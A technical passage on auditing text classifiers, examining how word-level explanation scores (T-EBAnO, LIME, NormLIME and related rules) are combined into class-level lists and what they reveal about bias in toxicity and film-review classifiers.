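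An auditor could learn more about Clean comments from the deletions if the absolute influence didn't discard negative scores. When the word "gay" raises a harmless comment's probability of Toxic but the classifier still labels it Clean, deleting the word raises the probability of Clean and the nPIR is negative. A list of such words would show which ones put ordinary comments at risk of removal.

Ventura and colleagues name "people" as one of the few inter-class concepts in this experiment, but it influences Toxic much more than Clean. Its absolute influence is 0.26 for Toxic and 0.02 for Clean, so its relative influence is 0.24 for Toxic and zero for Clean. It therefore distinguishes Toxic from Clean more than "idiot" does.

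Their reading has some support if one allows for the unexplained comments. The absolute influence is an average over a class, and most Clean comments add little or nothing to it. If the entire Clean total came from the 12% of comments with an influential cluster, the average among those would be 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17. The same calculation for Toxic gives 0.26/0.98, or about 0.27. The Clean figure is rough because 0.02 is rounded, but the ratio of Toxic to Clean falls from 13 to less than 2. "People" may matter in both classes whenever deletions have any effect. Readers need the share of explained comments next to each word list to see this.

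### Two readings of the identity words

Ventura and colleagues first interpret the scores for "woman", "black", "white" and "gay" as showing that the model has learned to recognise racist or sexist comments when these words are present. A few lines later they treat the same results as a sign that a carelessly trained model can absorb prejudice.

The scores are compatible with a classifier that reacts to "black" only in racist remarks and with one that reacts to it everywhere. In a racist comment, deleting the word lowers the probability of Toxic for both classifiers, so the word gets a positive nPIR in both cases. Only the second classifier also flags some harmless comments because of the word, and the Toxic average then includes these false alarms along with the real abuse. Computing the absolute influence separately for correctly and wrongly flagged comments would be an easy first check.

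In one of the paper's examples, a commenter complains that criticising a black man gets you called a racist and criticising a woman gets you called a sexist, then calls the reader a fool. The LSTM gave this comment a 0.98 probability of being Toxic. Two deletions, with nPIR scores of 0.839 and 0.883, removed "black man", "woman", "racist", "fool" and other words together. Ventura and colleagues consider the prediction trustworthy and say that the combination "black man", rather than "black" alone, makes the comment toxic. But "fool" is an insult, and deleting it may account for much of the effect. Changing "black man" to "tall man" while keeping "fool" would show whether the identity words contributed.

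The politician's surname needs a similar test. The LSTM labelled the sentence with "an awesome man" Clean and the one with "an intellectual" Toxic. Both sentences contain the surname, so it isn't enough on its own to trigger the Toxic label, but it may still contribute. An auditor could check this by putting an unknown surname into the same two sentences.

There is good reason to suspect that at least part of the influence is prejudice. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, cites a 2018 finding that identity terms become false signals of toxicity when they occur disproportionately often in abusive training examples. According to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), classifiers that learn such signals penalise neutral and even anti-racist comments. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024)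 reports that a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged." a 0.88 probability of being toxic, and a sentence supporting a bill on homosexual marriage 0.62. Both are plainly false alarms, but attributing them to the identity words would require testing the same sentences with those words changed.

### Matched sentences

Matched sentences differ only in the group they mention, so a difference in the predictions must come from the identity term. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used such sentences to test four large language models prompted to detect hate speech. The sentences came from HateCheck, a published test set, which has 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates,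 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

For each group $g$ they computed the excess error

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\right),$$

where $T$ is the set of templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misjudges template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 if it judges it correctly. The formula compares each error with the average for the other six groups on the same sentence. Wang and Song apply it separately to the hateful and harmless templates, which distinguishes missed abuse from false alarms.

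All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts) above 0.95. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the same sentence about women. Its stated reasons were that the first was hate speech and the second was personal dislike. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates they compared for Hy4. A model's stated reasons need not match what produced its answer, but the wrong labels are still errors.

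They then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the excess fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. For immigrants, whom the definition leaves out, Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

If a classifier overlooks abuse of women, "woman" will tend to have little influence on Toxic. An auditor who checks a Toxic word list for prejudice would miss this fault, because they would be looking for identity words with high scores and would find the low score reassuring.

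Much of GLM-5.3-Flash's apparent bias in false alarms came from the choice of test sentences. The model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 false alarms involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and HateCheck has such sentences for only some groups. On the matched templates, the excess was only 3.6 points. The 95% interval, based on 96 harmless templates, runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so a small real bias is still possible.

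These results concern prompted language models and are not direct evidence about the older LSTM. The test needs only a classifier's outputs, so Ventura and colleagues could have run it on theirs.

### Error rates by group

Template sentences are simpler than real comments, so an auditor should also compare the classifier's error rates on real comments about different groups. These are the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless comments it flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of toxic comments it misses.

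*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) studied how well word-level explanations agree with such measures, using Civil Comments and a second toxicity dataset. For each comment, the researchers took the strongest score an explanation method gave to an identity word. They compared it with the change in probability when they swapped the group for another, such as "Muslim" for "Christian". The two were clearly correlated for the best of 16 explanation variants. On BERT, the best results came from occlusion, which removes one word at a time and so resembles T-EBAnO's deletions.

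This supports using local scores to find individual comments where a group's name affects the prediction. However, the same explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, so a lower rank for "black" in one toxicity classifier's word list is weak evidence that it is fairer than another.

Wang and colleagues retrained one of their BERT classifiers with added copies of the training comments in which the group was swapped, a technique that trains a model to ignore which group a comment mentions. For race, the retrained classifier was almost insensitive to the identity words, but its error rates were less equal between comments about black and white people. The average change in probability after a swap fell from 3.17 points to 0.50, while the gap in false positive rates grew from 0.5 points to 5.9 and the gap in false negative rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5. None of the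 methods they tried improved every measure for every kind of bias.

Such gaps can persist because comments about different groups also differ in topic, tone and dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes research in which classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. Tweets in dialect may contain no identity words, so a classifier could be severely biased even if "black" doesn't appear in a class-level list.

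Error rates also have a weakness, because they measure agreement with human labels, which can be biased. The same review reports that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. If their ratings decide the labels, a classifier that copies their judgement will appear accurate. Matched sentences are less affected because every version of a template has the same label.

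### Repairing a classifier from its word list

NLPGuard uses a list of influential words to change the classifier. Two of its authors, Greco and Cerquitelli, also worked on T-EBAnO. It has three parts:

1. The Explainer scores the words in each text and combines the scores. It adds up a word's scores and divides by the number of times the word occurs, whereas T-EBAnO divides by the number of documents in the class. A rare word with a strong effect can therefore rank high.
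2. The Identifier decides which of the top words refer to one of the nine characteristics protected by the UK Equality Act, among them race, sex, religion and sexual orientation.
3. The Moderator edits the training data to weaken the link between these words and the label. The developers then train a new classifier on the result.

Greco and colleagues tested the approach on the BERT classifier mentioned above, which had labelled 36,148 of 153,164 Wikipedia comments toxic. They computed the local scores with Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's internal sensitivity to each word instead of deleting words. It took 0.2 seconds per text, against 30 seconds for SHAP, and the two methods agreed on 307 of the 400 most toxic words.

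GPT-3.5-Turbo, acting as the Identifier, marked 93 of the 400 words (23%) as protected. Two experts marked 72 and 66, and crowdworkers marked 108. A fixed dictionary from earlier research caught only nine, which is a strong reason to start from the classifier's own influential words. The estimate of how much the classifier relies on protected words depends a good deal on who marks them.

They then compared five ways of editing the training data. The table measures accuracy with macro F1, which is the average of two scores, one for toxic texts and one for non-toxic texts. Each score balances missed cases against false alarms.

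| Change to the training data | Protected words in the top 400 | Of these, already in the original list | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 93 | 0.815 |
| Remove sentences with protected words | 37 | 16 | 0.816 |
| Remove only the protected words | 40 | 21 | 0.828 |
| Replace each with a random similar word | 56 | 36 | 0.812 |
| Add copies with several similar words | 80 | 50 | 0.783 |
| Replace each with a more general word | 51 | 32 | 0.812 |

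Both kinds of removal cut the number of protected words by more than half without lowering F1. AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic texts above others, fell from 0.986 to 0.981. In employees' reviews of their companies, a kind of text the classifier had not seen in training, the number of protected words fell from 76 to 16 when the Moderator removed sentences and to 19 when it removed only the words.

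The third column shows a limit of the approach. After sentence removal, 21 of the 37 protected words were new to the list, so the retrained classifier had partly replaced old identity words with others. In a test on political tweets and Reddit comments, the replacement was complete. The original sentiment classifier had 16 protected words among its 200 most negative. After word removal and retraining it again had 16, only two of them from the original list. (Greco and colleagues left out the neutral texts in this test because they saw no specific patterns there for a model to learn, much as Ventura and colleagues concluded about Clean comments.)

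Greco and colleagues measure fairness only by counting protected words, a standard known as fairness through unawareness. They report fewer false positives overall after removal, but do not report error rates by group. Those rates are needed because a classifier can rely less on identity words while the gaps between groups widen, as the swapped-comment experiment by Wang and colleagues shows.

Removal may also weaken the detection of real hate speech. Balkır and colleagues used the example "I hate women" to argue that the name of the group is part of what makes the sentence hateful. A classifier trained on data without such words has fewer chances to learn this. If attacks on groups are a small share of toxic comments, the overall F1 could rise even as the classifier misses more of these attacks. Running HateCheck's hateful templates before and after the repair would show whether detection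 gets worse.

The Identifier also classifies words without their context, so "black" counts as protected even when it describes a desk. It checks only for the characteristics named in the Act. If applied to the LSTM, NLPGuard would probably mark "woman", "black", "white" and "gay" for removal, but it would leave the second most influential word for Toxic in the training data, because that word is a politician's surname and not a protected characteristic.

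## Film reviews: when both classes share their most influential words

The Toxic and Clean lists had little in common, but in their second main experiment, on IMDB film reviews, Ventura and colleagues found the same everyday words near the top of both the Positive and Negative lists. The classifier, a BERT model further trained on the reviews, labels 86% of test reviews correctly. The comparison with LIME and SHAP used a different BERT model. The team analysed 400 reviews, 202 Positive and 198 Negative, and made almost 100,000 local explanations, about 250 per review.

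Five words are among the six highest absolute scores in both classes. Subtracting each word's Negative score from its Positive score gives its relative influence on Positive:

| Word | Absolute influence on Positive | Absolute influence on Negative | Relative influence on Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| movie | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| one | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| like | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
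| story | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The article's text gives 0.35 for "movie" and 0.11 for "film", but its absolute scores imply the reverse. If the two numbers are swapped, both match the implied values to two decimal places, so the words are probably in the wrong order. The manuscript version by Ventura and colleagues has the same order, so a typesetting error is unlikely.

### Why "film" outranks "great"

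The relative score is supposed to discard words that influence several classes, but here it ranks one of them, "film", first for Positive. "Film" has a relative influence of 0.35, compared with 0.17 for both "great" and "love" and 0.12 for both "good" and "best". Ventura and colleagues note that "film" and "movie" remain very relevant for Positive after the subtraction, but they don't treat this as a fault of the score.

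All five shared words score higher for Positive than for Negative. Together they have 1.85 for Positive and 1.07 for Negative, 1.73 times as much. If such a gap affects generic words across the board, subtraction can't remove them. Let $g$ be the Negative score of a word that favours neither class, and let Positive scores be larger by a factor $r$. The word's relative influence on Positive is then

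$$rg-g=(r-1)\,g.$$

The remainder after the subtraction is proportional to $g$, so it is largest for the most common words. With $r=1.73$, a neutral word that scores 0.25 for Negative, as "film" does, would have a relative influence of 0.18 on Positive, slightly more than "great" has. A rarer neutral word with a Negative score of 0.02 would have a relative influence of only 0.01, too small to notice.

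Dividing by the number of documents in each class doesn't solve the problem, since the two classes have almost the same number of reviews. The gap arises because the words in an average review receive a higher total score in one class than in the other.

The same gap lowers the scores on the Negative list, because a word has to offset the general advantage of Positive before it has any relative influence on Negative. This may be one reason those scores are so low, at 0.07 for "worst", 0.06 for "bad" and 0.05 for "awful".

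Ratios are less sensitive to scale. If every Positive score doubled, every ratio of Positive to Negative would also double, and the words would stay in the same order. The next table compares the five shared words with three words of praise. The Negative scores for "good", "great" and "love" are about 0.09, 0.03 and 0.02, calculated by subtracting each word's relative influence from its absolute influence on Positive (0.21, 0.20 and 0.19).

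| Word | Ratio of Positive to Negative | Ratio after adding 0.02 to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| love | about 10 | 5.3 |
| great | about 7 | 4.4 |
| film | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| good | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| one | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| story | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| movie | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| like | 1.3 | 1.3 |

"Love" and "great" now lead by a wide margin, but their ratios are uncertain because the Negative scores are small and rounded. The true ratio for "love" could be from about 6 to 19. Ratios can also exaggerate the influence of rare words. A word that appears in the chosen cluster of a single Positive review, and in no Negative one, can score at most 1/202, or 0.005, yet its ratio is infinite. A common remedy is to add a small constant to both scores. Adding 0.02 brings the rare word's ratio down to about 1.2, lower than that of every word in the table. The choice of constant is a matter of judgement, as are the weights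 in T-EBAnO's formula for choosing clusters.

A ratio still doesn't separate "film" from "good". "Good" probably has a Negative score of 0.09 because unhappy reviewers also use it, as in "could have been good". No formula applied to the totals can distinguish such uses from real praise.

"Film" and "movie" are near-synonyms, and together they lean no further towards Positive than the other generic words do. Their combined scores are 1.08 for Positive and 0.62 for Negative, a ratio of 1.7. "One", "like" and "story" together have the same ratio, with scores of 0.77 and 0.45. Separately, "film" seems to be a more Positive word than "movie" in the table. Some reviewers may prefer one word to the other, and the classifier may have learned this. Swapping the two words throughout the reviews would show whether the classifier treats them differently.

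### Possible causes of the gap

Ventura and colleagues don't explain why the shared words score higher for Positive, so what follows is inference from the way the scores work. Every word in a review's chosen cluster receives the cluster's full nPIR, and a word that occurs there several times receives it several times. Adding up the absolute influence of all words in a class therefore gives

$$\sum_{l}\text{GAI}(c,l)=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{d}\max(0,\text{nPIR}_d)\,k_d,$$

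where $\text{GAI}(c,l)$ is the absolute influence of lemma $l$ on class $c$, $N_c$ is the number of documents predicted as that class, the sum on the right covers these documents, and $k_d$ is the number of words in the chosen cluster, including repeats. The class total is thus an average of cluster length multiplied by nPIR. If the chosen clusters had an nPIR of 0.9 in both classes but contained 26 words in Positive reviews and 15 in Negative ones, the totals would be 23.4 and 13.5. That would be enough to produce a gap of 1.73 without any difference in how strongly the classifier relied on the words.

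Clusters of this length are realistic. The baseline test used about 460 random groups per review, five of every size up to 80% of the text, so the reviews averaged roughly 115 words. In the comparison with LIME and SHAP, the clusters covered about 20% of a review, or 23 words at that length. Those clusters were selected with a formula that favors short ones. The class score instead uses the cluster with the highest nPIR, and that step doesn't favor short clusters. Any group of 23 words from a film review has a good chance of including "film" or "movie".

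Positive reviews might have longer clusters because their praise is more spread out or because the reviews themselves are longer. Deleting a lot of text may also push this classifier towards Negative, whichever words are missing. Large clusters would then get high scores in Positive reviews simply because they are large.

Repeated words can have a similar effect. One review that Ventura and colleagues print in full uses "movie" or "movies" eleven times. If ten of those were in a cluster with an nPIR of 0.9, the review would add 9 to the sum for "movie". In a class of about 200 reviews, that would raise the word's absolute influence by 0.045. If reviewers who liked a film also mention "film" more often, part of that word's lead comes from repetition. Counting each lemma once per review would remove this effect, but not the effect of cluster length.

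The gap could also come from reviews without an influential cluster. A single cluster reached an nPIR of 0.5 in 75% of the 400 reviews, but Ventura and colleagues don't give this figure for each label. If most of the remaining 25% were Negative, the average for that class would be lower.

An earlier version of the experiment provides slight evidence that cluster length isn't the only cause. In the 2021 preprint, Ventura and colleagues chose the number of clusters with a formula that divides each nPIR by the number of words in the cluster, which strongly favours short clusters. "Film" and "movie" were still prominent in the relative list for Positive and absent from the one for Negative. However, the preprint gives no scores for these words, and it uses the same number of reviews with the same split between the labels, so it doesn't count as a second sample.

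An auditor could answer much of this question without running the classifier again. The stored explanations contain the length and nPIR of every chosen cluster, and averaging these values for each class would show where the gap comes from.

Ventura and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses shared words such as "film" in combination with others that express the writer's mood, as in "This film is not as good as expected". This is possible, since BERT reads words in context. But "movie" also shared a high score in the short "very awful" review, where deleting the two adjectives alone had a slightly larger effect. To support their explanation, one would have to delete "film" alone, then "good" alone, then both. If deleting both has no more effect than deleting "good", then "film" received its score only because it was in the same cluster.

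### "Book" as a Negative word

The most surprising word in the Negative list is "book", with a relative influence of 0.07, the same as "worst" and slightly above "bad" and "awful". Ventura and colleagues looked through the dataset and noticed that reviews of films based on books tend to be negative, typically because the book is more detailed or a little different. They consider this a bias that the model has learned, since a film's evaluation doesn't have to depend on a comparison with a book.

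The general advantage of Positive can't explain this result, because it works in the opposite direction. "Book" is not among the six highest absolute scores for Negative, the lowest of which is 0.12. Its Negative score must therefore be between 0.07 and about 0.12, and its Positive score between zero and about 0.05. Even at the top of these ranges, its Negative score is more than twice its Positive score, while every shared word scores higher for Positive.

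The score for "book" may rest on only a few reviews. With about 198 reviews predicted Negative, a score of 0.07 corresponds to a total of about 14 points. Each occurrence of a word can add at most one point, so the score requires at least 14 occurrences of "book". These could come from 14 different reviews or from three reviewers who compared a film with its source at length, and the published score would be the same. The gaps between neighbouring words are smaller still. "Book" leads "awful" by 0.02, or about four points.

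Resampling would show how much this matters. The procedure, known as the bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Draw 400 reviews at random from the original 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Recompute every word's scores from the stored local explanations.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of each word's scores.

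Suppose "book" has no influence on Positive. If its 14 points come from 14 reviews with one point each, the score's bootstrap range is roughly 0.04 to 0.11, and the word fairly reliably leans towards Negative. If they come from only three reviews, about one resample in twenty contains none of those reviews and gives a score of zero. The bootstrap needs no further runs of the classifier, so it adds little computation.

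Resampling can't correct for how "book" was chosen. The reviews contain so many different words that some topic words will reach the top of a list by luck, and an analyst looking for surprises will pick out those words. A fair test would find the surprising words in one set of reviews and measure their influence in another.

Even a stable score would leave the meaning open. At least three accounts fit it:

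- BERT may have understood the comparison in a sentence such as "The book was much better". This is a real complaint about the film, and a classifier that counts it as Negative is doing its job.
- BERT may treat any mention of a book as a bad sign, even in praise. This would be the bias that Ventura and colleagues describe.
- "Book" may have shared clusters with words such as "worse" or "disappointing" and had no influence of its own.

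Deleting "book" can't separate the first two accounts because it removes both the word and the comparison, leaving "The was much better". The probability of Negative may fall under either account. Rewriting the reviews would be more informative. An experimenter could add "The story comes from a book" to favourable reviews and "The story comes from a play" to copies of them. If the book version gets a consistently higher probability of Negative, the classifier reacts to the mere mention of a book. In unfavourable reviews, the experimenter could change "The book was much better" to "The book was much worse". A large effect here and none in the favourable reviews would support the first account. If neither change has any effect, the third account becomes the most likely.

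The choice of reviews matters in such a test, because small effects barely change the probability of a very confident prediction. Classifiers like BERT add up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's. Lowering the log-odds by 1 takes a probability of 0.99 only to 0.97, but takes 0.68 to 0.44 and flips the label. Counting flipped labels among reviews at 0.99 could therefore miss a real bias against books, so the experimenter should either measure changes in log-odds or include plenty of reviews with probabilities near 0.5.

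### One odd review in a class total

The 400 reviews also include the favourable one that BERT labelled Negative because of two occurrences of "there". Deleting them gave an nPIR of 0.651, which corresponds to a fall in the probability of Negative from 0.99 to about 0.37. That is alarming for anyone deciding if this prediction can be trusted, whether the fall came from removing the word or from damaging the sentence.

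This review adds very little to the class total for "there". If this cluster had the highest nPIR of all the clusters in the review, "there" receives 0.651 twice, or 1.30 points. Dividing by about 198 reviews gives 0.007. It would take seven or eight similar reviews to bring "there" to 0.05, the relative influence of "awful". Any influence on Positive would then be subtracted, and common words tend to score higher for Positive in this experiment, so "there" could decide several Negative predictions and still have a relative influence of zero.

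"There" is also common enough that it can end up in many clusters whose effect comes from other words, and each of those clusters would add to its score. Its score would be equally high whether it tipped eight predictions by itself or only accompanied the decisive words in eight clusters. To tell the difference, a reader needs the clusters behind the score, or at least the number of reviews in which the word made up most of its cluster.

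The same review also shows how the class list can omit a more plausible cause. Deleting all the review's adjectives scored 0.884, more than deleting "there". Ventura and colleagues describe these adjectives as general words, such as "many", "other" and "big", and take the result as another reason to distrust the prediction. But the adjectives also included "bad" twice, in "not so bad" and "a bad risk". A classifier that overlooks the "not", or gives too much weight to the "risk", would make this mistake. Because the class scores use only word clusters, the review may add "there" to the Negative total and leave out "bad".

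The class totals are grouped by predicted label, so words from this favourable review count towards Negative. At 86% accuracy, about 56 of the 400 predictions should be wrong. If half of those were favourable reviews labelled Negative, a separate list for those 28 would give "there" an absolute influence of about 0.05 from this review alone, seven times its contribution to the full Negative list. Such a list would be noisy, but an auditor could use it to find odd results like this one and then read the reviews.

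## Other ways to combine local scores: erasure, LIME, anchors and SHAP

T-EBAnO's absolute influence is one of several formulas for combining local scores, and the choice of formula can change which word ranks first. In an invented example, a classifier has labelled four restaurant reviews Negative, and a local method has given each word a weight for that label.

| Word | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Total absolute weight in Positive reviews |
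|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | 0.90 |
| rude | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | – | 0 |
| cheap | 0.40 | -0.30 | – | – | 0.10 |
| inedible | – | – | 0.60 | – | 0 |
| bland | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0 |

"Food" has moderate weight in most reviews of either class. "Cheap" supports Negative in a complaint about cheap furniture but counts against it in a remark about cheap drinks. "Inedible" and "bland" each matter in a single review, and no other word has any weight in review 4.

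### Averaging the effect of erasing a word

The simplest rule erases one word at a time and averages the effect over all the texts that contain it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measure the effect on the classifier's loss, $S(e,c)=-\log P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the probability it gives to the correct label $c$ of text $e$. The loss is near zero when the classifier is confident and right. A word's importance is the average relative rise in the loss:

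$$I(w)=\frac{1}{|E_w|}\sum_{e\in E_w}\frac{S(e,c,\neg w)-S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}.$$

Here $E_w$ is the set of texts that contain the word, and $S(e,c,\neg w)$ is the loss after erasing it. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, but this order matches its tables, where important words have positive scores.)

Li and colleagues applied the rule to three networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose sentences and phrases are labeled on a five-point scale from strong negative to strong positive. For the most accurate network, an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions, "masterpiece" scored highest (104), followed by "sweetest" (47), "dreadful" (44) and "stillborn" (21). More common words such as "best" (4.9) and "love" (1.7) scored far lower.

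Scores as high as 104 are possible because the formula divides by the original loss, which is tiny for a confident prediction. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, the score is about 103. If the probability starts at 0.60 and falls to the same 0.35, the score is about 1.1. A few very confident predictions can therefore dominate a word's average. Sentiment words mostly scored higher in the two LSTMs than in a plain recurrent network. Li and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's better control over what information it passes on, but more confident predictions would also raise the scores. T-EBAnO's nPIR has a maximum of 1, so one document can't dominate a total to this extent.

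Li and colleagues use the correct label, whereas T-EBAnO uses the predicted one. They also keep negative scores, which help find errors because they mark words whose removal improves the prediction. "Skip" scored -0.83 in a favourable review that urged readers to "skip work" to see the film, and "revelatory" scored -0.90 in a negative review that praised one performance in an otherwise flat film. These scores come from single sentences, whereas averaging lets positive and negative effects cancel. In the restaurant reviews, "cheap" would average only 0.05 even though it matters in both reviews that contain it.

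### Combining LIME weights

Ribeiro and colleagues needed a score for each word in order to choose which LIME explanations a person should read. Their procedure, called submodular pick, scores a word $j$ by the square root of its summed weights:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i}|W_{ij}|},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the word's weight in document $i$. The procedure then selects documents one by one, each time taking the one that adds the highest total score of words not yet covered. In the restaurant example, review 1 comes first because it covers "food", "rude" and "cheap". Review 2 would add nothing new, so review 3 comes next and adds "inedible".

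The square root matters for this selection because it reduces the lead of very common words, but it doesn't change the order of the words, so the rule ranks them just as a plain sum would. It therefore favors frequent words, as the absolute influence does, and taking absolute values of the weights makes this worse. Suppose "the" has no real effect, but the instability of LIME that Knab and colleagues describe gives it a weight of either 0.02 or -0.02 in each of 5,000 reviews. The signed sum would be near zero. The sum of absolute weights is 100, while a word with a weight of 0.60 in 40 reviews reaches only 24.

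Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, propose two alternatives. One is the average absolute weight over the documents where the word has any weight:

$$I^{\text{avg}}_j=\frac{\sum_i|W_{ij}|}{|\{i:W_{ij}\neq 0\}|}.$$

Averaging removes the advantage of frequent words, but a word that occurs once with a high weight can now rank first. A weight of 0.50 also counts the same in every document, although it matters more where the other weights are small.

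*NormLIME* corrects for that. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, multiply each weight by the word's share of all the absolute weights in the same explanation, then average. For class $y$ the score is

$$S_y(j)=\frac{1}{|E_y(j)|}\sum_{i\in E_y(j)}\frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k|W_{ik}|}\,|W_{ij}|,$$

where $E_y(j)$ is the set of documents predicted as $y$ in which the word has a weight. "Inedible" has two thirds of the total weight in review 3, so it scores 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.40. "Bland" has all the weight in review 4 and scores 0.50, which puts it first.

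The evidence for NormLIME comes from images. Ahern and colleagues showed people pictures of the pixels that four methods rated as important for a handwritten digit, and asked which picture best highlighted what distinguishes that digit from the others. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME 438 and the two gradient-based methods 283 together. Like the survey ratings of T-EBAnO's explanations, these votes are weak evidence of faithfulness. Ahern and colleagues also report that NormLIME identified pixels vital to classification better than several other methods. They describe LIME's rule as the root of the summed squares, which differs from the formula above and would put "inedible" first instead of "food" in the restaurant example.

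The second proposal by van der Linden and colleagues lowers the score of words that matter in several classes. It starts from a word's root score in each class and divides by the sum over all classes:

$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_{c'}}|W_{ij}|}},$$

where $S_c$ is the set of documents predicted as class $c$. It then measures how evenly these shares are spread with Shannon entropy, $H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$, which is zero if one class has everything and highest if all classes have equal shares. The final score for a class is

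$$I^{H}_{cj}=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|},$$

with $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ the lowest and highest entropy of any word. "Rude" occurs only in Negative reviews and keeps its full root score. "Food" has equal totals in both classes and loses everything. "Cheap" has 73% of its root score in Negative, but an entropy of 85% of the maximum, so it keeps only 15%.

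The five rules each rank the same words differently. The erasure column uses the weights instead of relative changes in loss. The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Word | Erasure average | Root of sum | Average absolute weight | NormLIME | Class-consistency weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.30 | **0.95** | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| rude | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.15 | **0.89** |
| cheap | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
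| inedible | **0.60** | 0.77 | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| bland | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.71 |

### Which LIME ranking predicts the effect of deletion?

Van der Linden and colleagues compared the root rule, the average and the consistency weighting on two classifiers. They computed LIME explanations for texts the classifiers had not trained on, used each rule to combine the weights, and checked how well the resulting rankings predicted the effect of removing words.

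| | Sentiment | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp | about 20,000 posts |
| Classes | 2 | 20 |
| Classifier | LSTM | convolutional network |
| Accuracy | 85% | about 75% |
| Words removed per text | up to 20 | up to 50 |
| Best rule | average, by a small margin | consistency weighting, by a larger one |

From each text they removed the word that stood highest in the global ranking, then the next highest, and so on. They recorded the fall in the probability of the predicted class after each removal. The test score, a version of the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages these falls over all texts:

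$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{K}f(x^0)-f(x^k)\right\rangle.$$

Here $x^0$ is the original text, $x^k$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words, and the angle brackets mean an average over texts. If removing one word from a text lowers the probability by 0.30 and removing two lowers it by a total of 0.40, the text's score for $K=2$ is (0 + 0.30 + 0.40)/3, or about 0.23.

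The root rule did only slightly better than removing words at random, and no better for the first few words, so the top of its ranking was uninformative. Both alternatives produced much steeper falls. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that consistency weighting did better on newsgroups because of the number of classes. A weight against one label is also a weight for the other when there are only two, but with 20 classes an explanation covers only the predicted label. A word that is decisive for one class may therefore have low weights in posts from the other 19, which lowers its average.

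Van der Linden and colleagues built the rankings from the same texts on which they ran the removals, which favours the average. If a word occurs in only one text, its average equals its local weight there, so the global ranking partly reproduces LIME's ranking for that text. A fairer test would compute the averages on half of the texts and remove words from the other half.

The removal test used rankings for the whole model, so the evidence for class-level lists is a set of plots showing the top ten words for eight of the newsgroups, with words placed close together if their GloVe vectors are similar. With the root rule, hockey, baseball and space had recognisable groups of words, but common words and punctuation appeared for several classes. With consistency weighting, all eight classes had distinct groups. Since GloVe similarity doesn't depend on the classifier, the plots show only that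 the lists make sense to a reader.

### Shared words: weighting against subtraction

In the film reviews, subtraction left "film" at the top of the relative list for Positive, but consistency weighting would have moved it down. The next table shows the absolute scores from that experiment after this weighting, where entropy is highest for a word split evenly between the classes and lowest for a word confined to one class.

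| Word | Relative influence on Positive | Consistency-weighted score for Positive |
|---|---|---|
| love | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| great | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| film | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| one | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| good | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| movie | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The order of "love" and "great" is again uncertain, but both score well above "film". The weighting works better here because entropy barely changes near an even split. For a neutral word with the generic words' ratio of 1.73, subtraction leaves 42% of the Positive score, while consistency weighting leaves only about 1% of the root score.

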